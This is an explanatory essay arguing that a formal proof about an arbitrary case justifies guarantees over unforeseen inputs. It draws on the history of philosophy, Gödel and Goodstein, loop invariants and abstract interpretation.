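# Whether formal guarantees over all inputs require foreseeing every case

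## What a guarantee over all inputs claims, and the objection to it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does what its designers require. Research on it began in the 1960s, and engineers have since used it on driverless trains, aircraft flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. An engineer who has tested a program can report only that it worked on the inputs she tried, but one who has verified it claims that it will behave correctly on every input it can receive, including inputs nobody has thought of.

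*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on the software inside artificial organs (SaMD stands for "software as a medical device"), makes the claim about as strongly as anyone does. It argues that testing reaches only the failures somebody thought of in advance, whereas the dangerous failures of a pump that runs for months inside a patient are the ones nobody anticipated. Formal verification, according to the paper, covers those too. Several of its authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software. But they can cite Line 14 of the Paris Métro, where proof entirely replaced unit testing (the separate testing of each part of a program) and the developers report no faults since the line opened in October 1998. That record still consists only of observed cases, so it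 cannot by itself show that a claim about unobserved ones was justified.

Whether anyone ever is entitled to such a claim is a question much older than computers. Stating it properly takes a handful of terms.

### The parts of the claim

A system here means anything that takes an input and responds to it, such as a program, a circuit or a pump controller. The input domain of a guarantee is the set of inputs the guarantee covers. A definition specifies this set, so its members don't have to be listed. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), for example, is a test environment for AI agents that translate programming problems into formal language. The agent has to write a precondition, a short logical expression that is true for exactly the inputs that satisfy the constraints in the problem statement. If a statement allows any list of up to a hundred whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, the precondition takes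 a line or two, while the domain has about 10³⁰⁰ members.

A universal claim is a statement that every member of the domain has a given property. An instance is one case the claim covers, such as the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4].

The property comes from a specification, an exact statement of what should be true of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports Raymond Turner's idea that a statement becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If the system doesn't match the statement, people then correct the system, whereas they would correct the statement if it were only a description.

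With D for the input domain, S for the system and P for the property, the guarantee has this form:

for every x in D, P(S(x))

Read aloud: whichever member x of the domain you choose, what the system does when it receives x has the property P. (Often the property compares the output with the input. A sorted list must contain the same items as the original, for instance, so P has to take both into account.)

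For a system that never stops, such as a circuit or a heart pump, x is an entire history of signals rather than a single number. *FCP* (2026), which proposes a way to check artefacts that language models write, gives the exact form of the guarantee for such systems. A trace assigns a value to every input and output signal at every tick of the clock, without end. The guarantee is that for every trace the artefact can produce and every moment t, the property holds at t if the assumptions have held at each moment up to t. An assumption here is a statement about the system or the world that the proof uses but does not establish.

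Testing and proof are two ways to support a claim about all inputs. A test runs the system on a chosen input and compares the result with the specification. A proof is a series of steps in which each step follows by a rule of logic from definitions, assumptions or earlier steps, and the last step is the claim itself. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that tests check a specification against finitely many inputs, while proofs check it against all possible inputs.

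When a function has few possible inputs, testing can prove a claim about all of them. A function of a single byte has 256 possible inputs, so checking every one proves the claim by exhaustion, provided the function always gives the same answer for the same input. But even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take roughly 10²² years.

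### A small example

Suppose a program takes a positive whole number n and returns n² + n. The specification is that the result is even. Here D is the set of positive whole numbers, S is the program, and P is the property of being even.

Running the program for n = 1 to 5 gives 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30. These results confirm that the output is even in five cases, but they don't prove it for n = 6. The proof instead uses the fact that n² + n equals n(n + 1), the product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, and a product with an even factor is even, so n² + n is even for every n in the domain.

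Now take n = 7,919. The result is 7,919 × 7,920 = 62,718,480, which is even, as the proof guarantees. The number 7,919 doesn't appear in the proof, and a person could write those four sentences without ever having thought of it. The proof uses only the fact that 7,919 is a whole number with another whole number next to it, regardless of its size or whether it is prime or odd. Someone inclined to doubt general guarantees will ask whether this is enough to count as knowing anything about 7,919.

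An expression similar to the one in our example shows why testing alone leaves people uneasy. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 1 to 39, starting with 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A tester who stopped at 39 would have confirmed nearly eight times as many cases as we did for evenness, yet the claim that the expression always gives a prime would be false.

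### The objection

The doubt about guarantees over unforeseen cases can take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. The content of a universal claim is the content of all its instances taken together, and nothing more.
2. Whoever asserts a universal claim therefore needs grounds for each instance.
3. Nobody has grounds for a claim about a case they have not considered.

Therefore a guarantee over unforeseen cases is either unproved or empty.

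A guarantee over all inputs is unproved if the person giving it means it to cover cases she never considered. If she limits it to the cases she did consider, it only summarizes those cases and doesn't provide the assurance about other inputs that a guarantee is meant to give.

Each premise has some plausibility. If a customs officer certifies that none of the three crates in a shipment contains weapons, she has certified the first crate, the second and the third, and apparently nothing else. A larger shipment seems only to make the list longer. Since a single bad crate makes her certificate false, she is answerable for every crate, which is the reasoning behind premise 2. Premise 3 then looks like common sense, because an officer who has never heard of crate 412 cannot vouch for it. The premises should be examined in order, because the second relies on the first, and the third threatens the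 guarantee only if the second holds.

The sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), put forward an ancient version of the objection. In section 204 of the second book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he argues against induction, the inference from particular cases to a universal claim. He says his opponents must review either some of the particulars or all of them. If they review some, the induction is insecure, because one of the particulars they left out may contradict the universal claim. If they try to review all, they are attempting something impossible, because the particulars are infinite and indefinite.

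Objecting that a set of inputs is infinite is different from objecting that it is indefinite. The whole numbers are infinite, but it is clear what counts as a whole number. The situations an artificial heart will operate in during a patient's life may well be finite, but nobody can say beforehand what belongs in that collection or where it ends.

The dilemma was already old when Sextus used it. Philodemus, an Epicurean philosopher of the first century BCE, records a Stoic version in *On Methods of Inference* (translated 1941), which holds that examining all appearances is impossible and examining only some is inadequate. The Stoics also had an arithmetical example of an exception among ordinary cases. The square with sides of four is the only one whose perimeter equals its area, both being sixteen. Anyone who measured only squares with sides of one, two and three would find that the perimeter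 was the larger number every time.

The Epicureans answered that it is enough to examine many varied cases of the same kind, as long as no evidence contradicts the conclusion. A software tester might say something similar today. This is a reasonable argument for confidence, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, because any case left out of the sample could be an exception.

The Stoics did not abandon universal claims. They held that to establish that all men are mortal, one must demonstrate that men are mortal in so far as they are men, which counting dead men cannot do. They used the dilemma against generalizing from counted cases but still accepted demonstration. Sextus had attacked demonstration too, earlier in the same book.

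A related objection appears in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calls it the Enumeration Paradox. Yao argues that people turn to machine learning because they cannot list all the safety rules a system would need, but that making the learned system safe would require training examples that only such a list could supply. The preprint then gives five mathematical arguments that alignment is impossible, but the paradox comes before them and must be judged separately. It assumes that safety in unlisted cases can come only from a list. This assumption closely resembles premises 2 and 3, and Yao gives readers who reject those premises no separate reason to accept it.

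### Four things one might have to foresee

"Foresee" covers several different demands, which is part of the trouble. These demands are easy to confuse, as a paper by Malhotra and colleagues shows. In one passage they promise a check against every possible failure mode of a device, and in another, coverage of every execution that the specification allows. The first promise is much larger. Mehak Makhija, a validation specialist who contributed to the paper, writes in it that a proof is "only as meaningful as the requirements and model" behind it. The model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof is about.

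A person who gives a guarantee might have to foresee the inputs, how the system behaves on them, the kinds of environments the system will encounter, or what the property requires in an unusual case. Foresight may be necessary for some of these but not others.

The objection most directly concerns the demand that designers foresee every input. For a heart controller, they would need to have imagined every sequence of sensor readings that could arrive over months of use.

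Someone can know exactly which inputs are possible without knowing what the system will do with a particular input. Before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis of the control software found five timing faults that surprised the developers who had written it. According to Malhotra and colleagues, the developers said that testing would have missed these faults, and a fault of the same kind later suspended the probe's operations in flight.

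A program's surroundings include the machine that runs it and the world around that machine. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, which takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small programs that engineers write to send many unusual inputs to a software library. The resulting proof covers exactly the calls that the harness makes to the library. It also depends on a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. If the real processor behaves differently from the model, the theorem is still true of the model, but the program may fail. For an artificial heart, the surroundings also include the battery and the patient's body.

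A property can be ambiguous even when the input is ordinary. Lahiri gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. A programmer could write a program for either reading and prove it correct for every list, but neither proof would show which result the user wanted. *FCP* therefore distinguishes whether an artefact conforms to the formal reading of a request from whether that reading captures what the request's author intended. It calls the first without the second false assurance.

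Unusual cases make this harder. Malhotra and colleagues mention a requirement that an artificial heart's software hand control to a backup if the main computer fails. If the main computer is still running but gives its answers half a second late, the word "fails" may not settle whether the backup should take over, and the person who wrote the requirement may never have considered the case.

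## How a proof about an arbitrary case covers cases nobody has considered

The first premise of the objection equates a universal claim with all its instances taken together. This is nearly right as far as truth and falsity go, since the claim is true if every instance is true and false if any instance is false. But even a complete list of instances doesn't include the fact that the list is complete. A customs officer who has certified crates one, two and three hasn't yet certified the shipment, because she also needs to know that there is no fourth crate, which isn't a fact about any of the three.

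### What makes a general statement true

Some general statements don't depend on a list of cases. In *Generality explained*, the philosopher Øystein Linnebo (2021) starts with two examples. Suppose every student of his was born on a Monday. This is true because of each student's birthday and the fact that he has no other students, so a new student born on a Thursday would make it false. Linnebo calls this kind of explanation instance-based. "Every whale is a mammal" also has what he calls a generic explanation, which is that being a mammal is part of what it is to be a whale. This explanation doesn't involve any particular whale, and no new whale could make the statement false.

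Some domains have no definite range of instances, so their instances can't be listed even in principle. For example, if the future is open, nothing yet settles which whales will exist in ten years. A statement about all whales, including future ones, can then be true only if something about whales in general makes it true.

Linnebo works this out in a theory of how states of the world make statements true. A state makes a universal statement true if, whenever one adds the information that some object exists, the state and that information together make the statement true of that object. The state need not contain any information about the object beforehand. In one of his examples, balls can be green, crimson or scarlet, and a state with no information already makes it true that every crimson ball is red. Similarly, someone who guarantees a program doesn't need a verdict on each input in advance,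 but her grounds must yield one when combined with any input that arrives.

Philosophers disagree about whether the truth of a universal statement requires anything beyond the truth of its instances. In *Hyperintensionality*, a discussion published in The Philosophers' Magazine, one speaker argues from necessitism, the view that whatever exists could not have failed to exist. If the domain can't vary, whatever makes all the instances true also makes the universal statement true, without the further fact that these are all the instances. This is a good defence of the first premise as an account of truth, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a statement is true, because a customs officer who accepts necessitism still has to find out how many crates there are.

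Many metaphysicians also hold that each instance partly explains the generalization. *Grounding and the explanatory role of generalizations* (2018) points out that this conflicts with the view, still common in the philosophy of science, that a law helps to explain its instances. Holding both views would make the explanation circular. Generic explanations make it possible to give up the claim that every generalization is partly explained by each of its instances, and Linnebo suggests doing so.

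Linnebo asks what makes general statements true, and he says explicitly that he isn't asking for evidence. The second and third premises are about evidence, so someone who fully accepts the first premise could still reject them if there is a way to have grounds for every instance at once.

### The rule of universal generalization

Logicians call the step from an arbitrary case to all cases universal generalization. To prove that every member of a domain D has the property P, a person introduces a name, say c, for a member of D. She assumes nothing about c except that it belongs to D. If she can derive from this that c has P, she may conclude that every member of D has P. In a formal system the restriction is a condition on symbols: the name c must not occur in any assumption that is still in force when she draws the conclusion, nor in the conclusion itself. (The assumption that c belongs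 to D is no longer in force by then, because she has turned it into the "if" of "if c belongs to D, then c has P".)

The rule works because no remaining assumption mentions c. Anyone can therefore replace c with 7,919 throughout the finished proof and obtain a correct proof about 7,919, and the same replacement works for every other number. A generic proof is a proof of this kind, which is about an arbitrary member of the domain and uses only what all members share.

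The second premise now looks true but much less demanding. Anyone who asserts a universal claim needs grounds for each instance, and a single generic proof supplies them. The third premise is false. Someone who has the proof but has never thought of 7,919 has no opinion about that number, but she already has everything she needs to settle whether the claim holds for it when someone brings it up.

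People can break the restriction without noticing, as in this faulty proof that the sum of two odd numbers is never divisible by 4. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. The sum of any two odd numbers is therefore (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2, which leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 4. The conclusion is false, because 1 and 3 are odd and their sum is 4.

The algebra is correct, but using the letter k for both numbers assumes that they are equal. The argument is therefore sound for pairs such as 7 and 7 but proves nothing about 1 and 3. The author's mistake was to assume something that the definition of the domain doesn't provide, rather than to overlook 1 and 3. A reader can catch this by comparing each step with the definition, without finding a counterexample. A proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof, would reject the argument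 at that point.

Generic proofs can still divide the domain into cases. For example, the proof that n² + n is even divides the numbers into even n and odd n. Somebody had to think of these two kinds, though not of every number, and the author must also prove that they cover every number. If she overlooks a kind, that proof will fail and she will discover the gap, whereas a tester who overlooks a kind of input gets no such warning.

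### The general triangle

The idea of an arbitrary number can seem puzzling, because such a number apparently can't be 7,919 or any other particular number. John Locke faced the same puzzle about triangles. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he wrote that forming the general idea of a triangle takes some pains, since it must be neither right-angled nor oblique, neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once".

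George Berkeley argued in the introduction to his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) that he could form no abstract idea of a triangle and that geometry doesn't need one. A geometer who proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles may have an isosceles right-angled triangle in front of him. The result applies to all other triangles because the proof doesn't use the right angle, the equality of the sides or their length.

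The usual proof that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles supports Berkeley's point, because no step depends on the triangle's shape. If we draw a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side, three angles meet at that corner on one side of the line. Together they make a straight angle, or two right angles. The middle one is the triangle's own angle at that corner, and the outer two equal its other two angles because the line is parallel to the opposite side.

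On Berkeley's account, "arbitrary" describes how the proof uses its example. It doesn't mean "typical" or "random"; measuring a randomly chosen triangle gives evidence about only that triangle. A diagram can mislead because it has properties that the definition doesn't require. In a drawing of a triangle with three acute angles, the height falls inside the figure, and a geometer may rely on this without saying so. The proof then fails for triangles with an obtuse angle, where the height can fall outside.

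Kit Fine still defends something like Locke's side of the dispute. He has long argued that arbitrary objects deserve a place in logic in their own right, and *Generic truthmaker semantics* (Fine 2025) outlines an account of "all" and "some" built on states that involve arbitrary objects rather than individual ones. If he is right, Berkeley dismissed such objects too quickly. Either way, the person who gives a guarantee would have to respect the same restriction.

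### Mathematical induction

Repeatedly adding 1 to the first whole number reaches any other whole number after finitely many steps. Mathematical induction uses this fact to prove that every whole number has a given property. It combines a proof that the first number has the property with a proof that whenever a number n has it, so does n + 1.

We can also prove by induction that n² + n is even for every positive integer n. For n = 1, it equals 2, which is even. If n² + n is even for some n, then the next value, (n + 1)² + (n + 1), is also even, because it equals n² + n plus the even number 2(n + 1). Applying this step 7,918 times from n = 1 would reach n = 7,919, but we know the result there is even without carrying out those steps.

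The second part of a mathematical induction is itself a generic proof, about an arbitrary n, so despite its name the method isn't the inference from observed cases that Sextus attacked. The formula n² + n + 41 produces 39 primes in a row, and any of them would establish the first part of an induction, but they don't help prove the second.

### Carnap's reply to the demand for every case

One way to justify induction is to make it part of what "whole number" means. A property is hereditary if, whenever a number n has it, so does n + 1. A whole number is then anything that has all the hereditary properties of zero.

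Critics objected that this definition was circular. To find out whether 3 is a whole number, they argued, one would have to check whether 3 has every hereditary property of zero. Being a whole number is one of those properties, so one would already have to know the answer. Defending the view that mathematics is a part of logic, the logician Rudolf Carnap replied in *The Logicist Foundations of Mathematics* (1931) that nobody proves a general statement of logic or mathematics by checking individual cases. He argued that those who demand this confuse "numerical" generality, which concerns objects already given, with "specific" generality, which people establish by deriving one condition from another.

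Carnap then carried out the supposedly impossible proof for the number 2. Let f be any hereditary property that zero has. Since f is hereditary, 1 also has it, and therefore so does 2. The derivation holds for every such property, including the property of being a whole number, and he didn't have to examine any of them.

Carnap credited the distinction to Felix Kaufmann, who took part in the Vienna Circle's discussions. Masi (2024), in *The Problem of Generalities. Carnap and Kaufmann in Comparison (1928-1934)*, reconstructs their exchange and illustrates both kinds. "All colours have a certain brightness and a certain degree of saturation" has specific generality, because having a brightness and a saturation is part of being a colour. "All men are between 40 cm and 1.5 m tall", which is false, has the other kind, because it amounts to a list of each man's height plus the statement that there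 are no other men.

According to Masi, Ernest Nagel thought the distinction little more than a triviality, and Kaufmann himself gradually dropped specific generality from the later 1930s. Nagel had a point, because any logic textbook contains the rule Carnap relied on. But anyone who makes the demand Carnap was answering, or who accepts the third premise of the objection, overlooks that rule.

Carnap claimed too much in one respect. He held that a statement about an arbitrary property is general only in the sense of being logically valid, and he treated derivation as the test of validity. At the same conference, Kurt Gödel announced a theorem showing that a general statement can hold without exception even though the accepted rules don't derive it. A statement's generality therefore can't consist in its being derivable, although deriving it is one way to establish that it is general.

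### Mill's charge

Kaufmann put the laws of nature on the empirical side of his distinction. "All men are mortal" belongs there too if the reason for believing it is that so many men have died. John Stuart Mill used this example in a famous objection to reasoning from general premises, in *A System of Logic* (1843), Book II, chapter 3. In the standard syllogism, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Mill argued that nobody can be sure that all men are mortal without already being sure that each individual man is. If it is doubtful whether Socrates is mortal, the general premise is equally doubtful, so the syllogism assumes what it is supposed to prove. Sextus had made much the same complaint.

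The Duke of Wellington was alive when Mill wrote, and Mill concluded that the real evidence that the Duke would die was the deaths of particular people before him. He thought the general statement that all men are mortal only records that evidence and serves as a reminder of what one may infer from it.

Mill is right about generalizations from experience. If we know of men's mortality only from observed deaths, first inferring "all men are mortal" adds no evidence that the Duke is mortal. Similarly, suppose an engineer concludes that a controller is safe on every input only because it passed a million tests. If she then deduces that it is safe on some new input, she has no better reason to believe this than the tests gave her.

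Whether the charge holds depends on how the person arrived at the general premise. The proof that n² + n is always even doesn't use the result for 7,919 as evidence, so someone who applies it to 7,919 isn't repeating a fact she used to establish the premise. Mill recognized this difference. In Book III he discusses a geometer who has shown that the angles of a triangle ABC add up to two right angles. Mill says the geometer extends the result to other triangles because the same reasoning would prove it of them, not because it is true of ABC. For this reason he denied that such a step was induction in the proper sense.

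He also believed that the axioms of geometry and arithmetic are themselves generalizations from experience. If so, their uncertainty carries over to the conclusion of a generic proof. That is a reasonable worry, but it concerns a few premises that anyone can read and question. It gives no reason to doubt the conclusion for 7,919 more than for 6, and it would remain even if someone had considered every input individually.

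### A proof as a method

In the 1930s Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov interpreted proof in a way that suits guarantees especially well. Their interpretation grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's intuitionism, which holds that a mathematical statement is true only if somebody can construct a proof of it. Under this interpretation, a proof that every x in D has P is a method that turns any x in D into a proof that x has P.

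In the running example, the method takes a whole number n and returns half of n² + n. If n = 2k, it returns k(n + 1). If n = 2k + 1, it returns n(k + 1). Both results are whole numbers, so n² + n is even. For n = 7,919, k is 3,959 and the method returns 7,919 × 3,960 = 31,359,240. Anyone can check that doubling this gives 7,919² + 7,919 = 62,718,480. A person who has the method has grounds for the claim about each n, in the same way that someone who can multiply has the answers to multiplications she has never seen.

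She still needs to know that the method works for every x. In 1962, Georg Kreisel proposed that a proof should consist of the method together with a second proof that the method works. But the second proof would also establish a universal claim, so the explanation seems to presuppose what it was meant to explain. Proof assistants, which are programs that help people write formal proofs, offer a practical solution. In Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof assistants, a proof of a universal claim is a function. The checker confirms from the function's text, without running it on any input, that its result will always be a proof of the right statement. The checker's rules also need a justification, but people can give it once, however many inputs there are.

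Brouwer and Heyting thought the constructive reading required a weaker logic than classical logic. If a universal claim is true only when there is a method, the absence of counterexamples doesn't make it true. A mathematician also can't assume in general that either every x has P or some x lacks it. Linnebo reaches a similar conclusion without equating truth with proof. On his analysis, classical logic is correct when the domain is a definite range of objects, while intuitionistic logic is safe even when the domain is open-ended.

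An infinite domain can be definite enough for classical logic. Linnebo (2026), in *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors*, discusses the view that mathematical objects come into being in a process that never finishes. He argues that even on this view, it is plausibly settled that adding 1 is the only way to generate new whole numbers, which would justify classical reasoning about all of them. He doesn't think the same is settled for sets. According to an abstract by Crosilla and Linnebo on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for the earlier paper, the mathematician Hermann Weyl had already distinguished inexhaustible domains that are "extensionally determinate" from those that aren't.

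Sextus's complaint that the particulars are infinite therefore does not undermine a guarantee whose input domain is exactly defined, even if the inputs are endless sequences of sensor readings.

### Instances without the general claim

A false claim can hold in a very large number of cases before it fails. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Up to 10, for example, the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 do, which is exactly half. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257. Brian Haselgrove used a general argument in 1958 to prove that an exception had to exist, and R. Sherman Lehman found a specific one two years later.

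A formal system can prove every instance of a general statement and still be unable to prove the statement itself, so having to stop is not the only problem with checking cases. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers that includes induction. Gödel numbered all its possible proofs and then constructed a sentence, usually called G, that is equivalent to "for every n, n is not the number of a proof of G."

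For any particular n, deciding whether n is the number of a proof of G takes only a calculation, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce each such calculation. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of G, so every calculation gives the result "no" and Peano arithmetic proves each instance: 0 isn't the number of a proof of G, 1 isn't, 2 isn't, and so on. G is then true as well, since it covers exactly the numbers in those instances, but Peano arithmetic doesn't prove it. So the first premise is still correct about when G is true, but having grounds for each instance separately doesn't amount to having grounds for G.

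A theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944 covers number sequences too long for anyone to write out. To build one, you write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents the same way, so that 4 becomes 2². You then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Next you write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41. The next values are 60 and 83. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. A sequence starting from 3 takes five steps, while one starting from 4 takes a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

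Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove the theorem for any particular starting number, because the sequence reaches 0 after finitely many steps, and writing out all the steps is a proof. But nobody could write out the steps for 7,919. We know that they end from Goodstein's own argument, which uses ordinals, numbers that continue counting past all the whole numbers. He assigned an ordinal to each term of a sequence so that the ordinals get smaller at every step, and ordinals can't keep getting smaller forever. This argument covers all starting numbers together. Mathematicians know that Peano arithmetic has a proof for 7,919 because they first proved the general theorem by other means, which is the reverse of the order the second premise requires.

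## How abstraction lets a proof cover every run of a program

A few lines of code can compute a Goodstein sequence, so a very short program can run for longer than anybody could follow. Most programs finish sooner but have far too many possible runs to try them all.

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to fully test one component of a computer at his university, a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each factor can have 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

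Modern hardware can now run that test. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take one machine about seven months, or a thousand machines five hours. But multipliers now handle larger numbers too, and testing every pair of 64-bit numbers is still infeasible.

Dijkstra also noticed that the circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life. Its users still need every one of them to be right, because nobody knows beforehand which few they will ask for. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" doesn't know the two values, and Dijkstra insisted that not knowing them was part of her job. He saw ignorance of particular cases as the reason programmers need a general guarantee, whereas the objection treats it as a reason nobody can give one.

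An engineer who looks only at the circuit's inputs and outputs can only test a sample of multiplications, which may miss whole classes of critical ones. Small doubts about components also add up. If a program has 1,000 components, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 1 in 23,000. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the circuit or program.

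### Invariants

The structure of a program is in its text, which can be short even when the run is long. This program multiplies a by b using only addition:

```
r := 0
i := 0
while i < b:
    r := r + a
    i := i + 1
```

The variable i counts the additions and r holds the running total. For a = 6 and b = 4, r goes through the values 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. The claim to prove is that for every whole number a and every whole number b ≥ 0, the program stops with r = a·b.

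The proof uses an invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and is preserved by every step, and so holds throughout. Here a step is one full round of the loop, and the invariant is

r = a·i and 0 ≤ i ≤ b

At the start r and i are both 0. Since 0 = a·0 and b isn't negative, the invariant holds.

Now suppose the invariant holds at the beginning of some round. The program adds a to r, which gives a·i + a = a·(i + 1), and then adds 1 to i, so the new r is again a times the new i. The program begins a round only if i < b, and i is a whole number, so the new i is at most b. The invariant therefore still holds when the round ends.

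The loop ends when i ≥ b. The invariant guarantees that i ≤ b and r = a·i, so at that point i = b and r = a·b.

We still have to show that the loop ends. The difference b − i drops by 1 in every round and can't fall below 0, so the loop ends after exactly b rounds. Goodstein used his shrinking ordinals for the same purpose.

This proof covers arbitrary a and b, and the argument about a single round is its inductive step. The proof is the same length for b = 4 and b = 10³⁰, although a computer doing a billion additions a second would need over a thousand times the age of the universe to finish the larger multiplication.

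Suppose the programmer had forgotten about negative numbers and claimed that the program works for every whole number b. For b = −3 the loop never starts and the program returns 0, which is wrong unless a is 0. She doesn't need to think of −3 to discover the mistake. To prove that the invariant holds at the start, she has to show that 0 ≤ b, and she can't.

A statement can be true in every run and still fail as an invariant. If a and b are positive, for example, r never exceeds a·b. But if all we know at the start of a round is that r ≤ a·b, then r might already equal a·b while i is still 0, and the round would raise r to a·b + a. No real run reaches that state, but r ≤ a·b doesn't rule it out. To prove that r never exceeds a·b, we have to prove the stronger claim that relates r to i.

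Dijkstra's example is a program that finds the remainder when a is divided by d, using division only to halve numbers. To divide 23 by 5, it sets r to 23 and doubles 5 until the result is greater than r, which gives 10, 20 and 40. Then it halves 40 repeatedly, and after each halving it subtracts the result from r if r is at least that large. Subtracting 20 leaves r = 3. Both 10 and 5 are greater than 3, so the program subtracts nothing more and stops when it gets back to 5, leaving 3 as the correct remainder.

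In the halving loop, r is always smaller than the current number when a round begins. Halving the number can break this relation (23 is smaller than 40 but not 20), but r is still less than twice the new number. If the new number fits into r, subtracting it makes r smaller than the number again; if it doesn't fit, r is already smaller. At the end r is less than d, and because the program only subtracts multiples of d, r differs from a by a multiple of d. It is therefore the remainder.

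Dijkstra called going through such possibilities "enumerative reasoning". Here there are only two possibilities, however large a and d are, because the loop contains one "if". Dijkstra thought people could rely on this kind of reasoning only in small amounts, and that the main purpose of abstraction was to keep the list of possibilities short.

The method was a few years old when he wrote. Peter Naur had published it in 1966 as "general snapshots", and Per Brinch Hansen (2002) listed it among Naur's fundamental contributions in *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award*. In 1967 Robert Floyd attached statements to the arrows of a flowchart and required a proof for each box that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out is true as well. Tony Hoare turned this into a system of logical rules in 1969, including the loop rule we used above. If one round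 of a loop preserves a statement whenever the loop condition is true, then a statement that is true before the loop is still true when the loop ends, and the loop condition is then false.

People objected even then that real computers don't do perfect arithmetic. A proof about the multiplication program doesn't help if a·b is too large for the machine to store. Dijkstra answered by stating which properties of arithmetic the proof uses. His remainder program, for instance, needs only exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 to 2a.

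### Letting a tool find the invariant

In these examples a person had to think of the invariant. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a theory called abstract interpretation, which lets a tool compute invariants automatically. The tool runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on the values themselves. Patrick Cousot writes in *Abstract Interpretation* that the underlying idea is that a proof can leave out the irrelevant details of the program and its specification.

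Suppose a program receives a number x between 0 and 10, then computes y = 2x + 1 and z = y − x. A tool that works with intervals stores only the lowest and highest possible values for each variable. It starts with [0, 10] for x and computes [1, 21] for y. For z, it computes the lowest y minus the highest x, 1 − 10 = −9, and the highest y minus the lowest x, 21 − 0 = 21, which gives [−9, 21]. The actual range is [1, 11], because z = 2x + 1 − x = x + 1.

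The tool's result proves that z ≥ −10 for every x from 0 to 10, including fractions. It doesn't prove that z ≥ 0, although this is also true. If the next line of the program takes the square root of z, the tool will warn that z might be negative. This is a false alarm, a warning about an error that no run of the program can produce.

To reach −9, the program would need both y = 1 and x = 10, but y is 1 only when x is 0. The tool keeps a separate interval for each variable, so it does not record how they are related. An abstraction is a simpler description that keeps some features of the cases and drops the rest. The intervals here are a sound overapproximation, meaning that they include every real behaviour and also some impossible ones. Anything we prove about all the behaviours they include is therefore true of every real run.

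An analysis is sound if everything it proves about the program is true, and complete if it can prove every relevant property that is true. The interval analysis is sound but not complete, because it can't prove z ≥ 0 even though that is true. It also can't prove z ≥ 2, but that warning is justified, because x = 0 gives z = 1. The two warnings look alike, so an engineer has to find out which one is real.

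An unsound method may make the opposite mistake of passing a faulty program. Cousot puts debugging in this class because it leaves out some runs. He also includes bounded model checking, which follows runs only up to a fixed number of steps.

Keeping more information removes the false alarm. A tool that stores y = 2x + 1 can simplify y − x to x + 1, which lies in [1, 11]. Cousot describes two kinds of abstraction that keep such relations. Octagons record limits on sums and differences of two variables, such as x − y ≤ −1, and this limit is enough to prove that z ≥ 1. Polyhedra record limits on any weighted sum of variables, so they can store y = 2x + 1 exactly. A richer description usually takes more time and memory.

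Suppose a program sets i to 0 and then runs a loop that adds 1 to i as long as i < 1,000. A tool that followed the loop round by round would record [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on a thousand times, and it would never finish if the loop had no limit. Cousot's remedy is widening, in which the tool replaces the upper end of the interval with infinity when it keeps growing. The tool then confirms that another round keeps i within [0, ∞), so this interval is an invariant, though a loose one. A round begins only if i is at most 999, so i is at most 1,000 when the round ends, and the tool can tighten the interval to [0, 1,000]. The whole analysis takes a handful of steps.

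For the multiplication program, such a tool would find only half of the invariant. Octagons can express 0 ≤ i ≤ b, but r = a·i multiplies two variables, and intervals, octagons and polyhedra can't express that for all a and i. The tool could prove that the counter stays within its limits, but a proof that the program multiplies correctly would need an abstraction that can express products, or a person to supply r = a·i.

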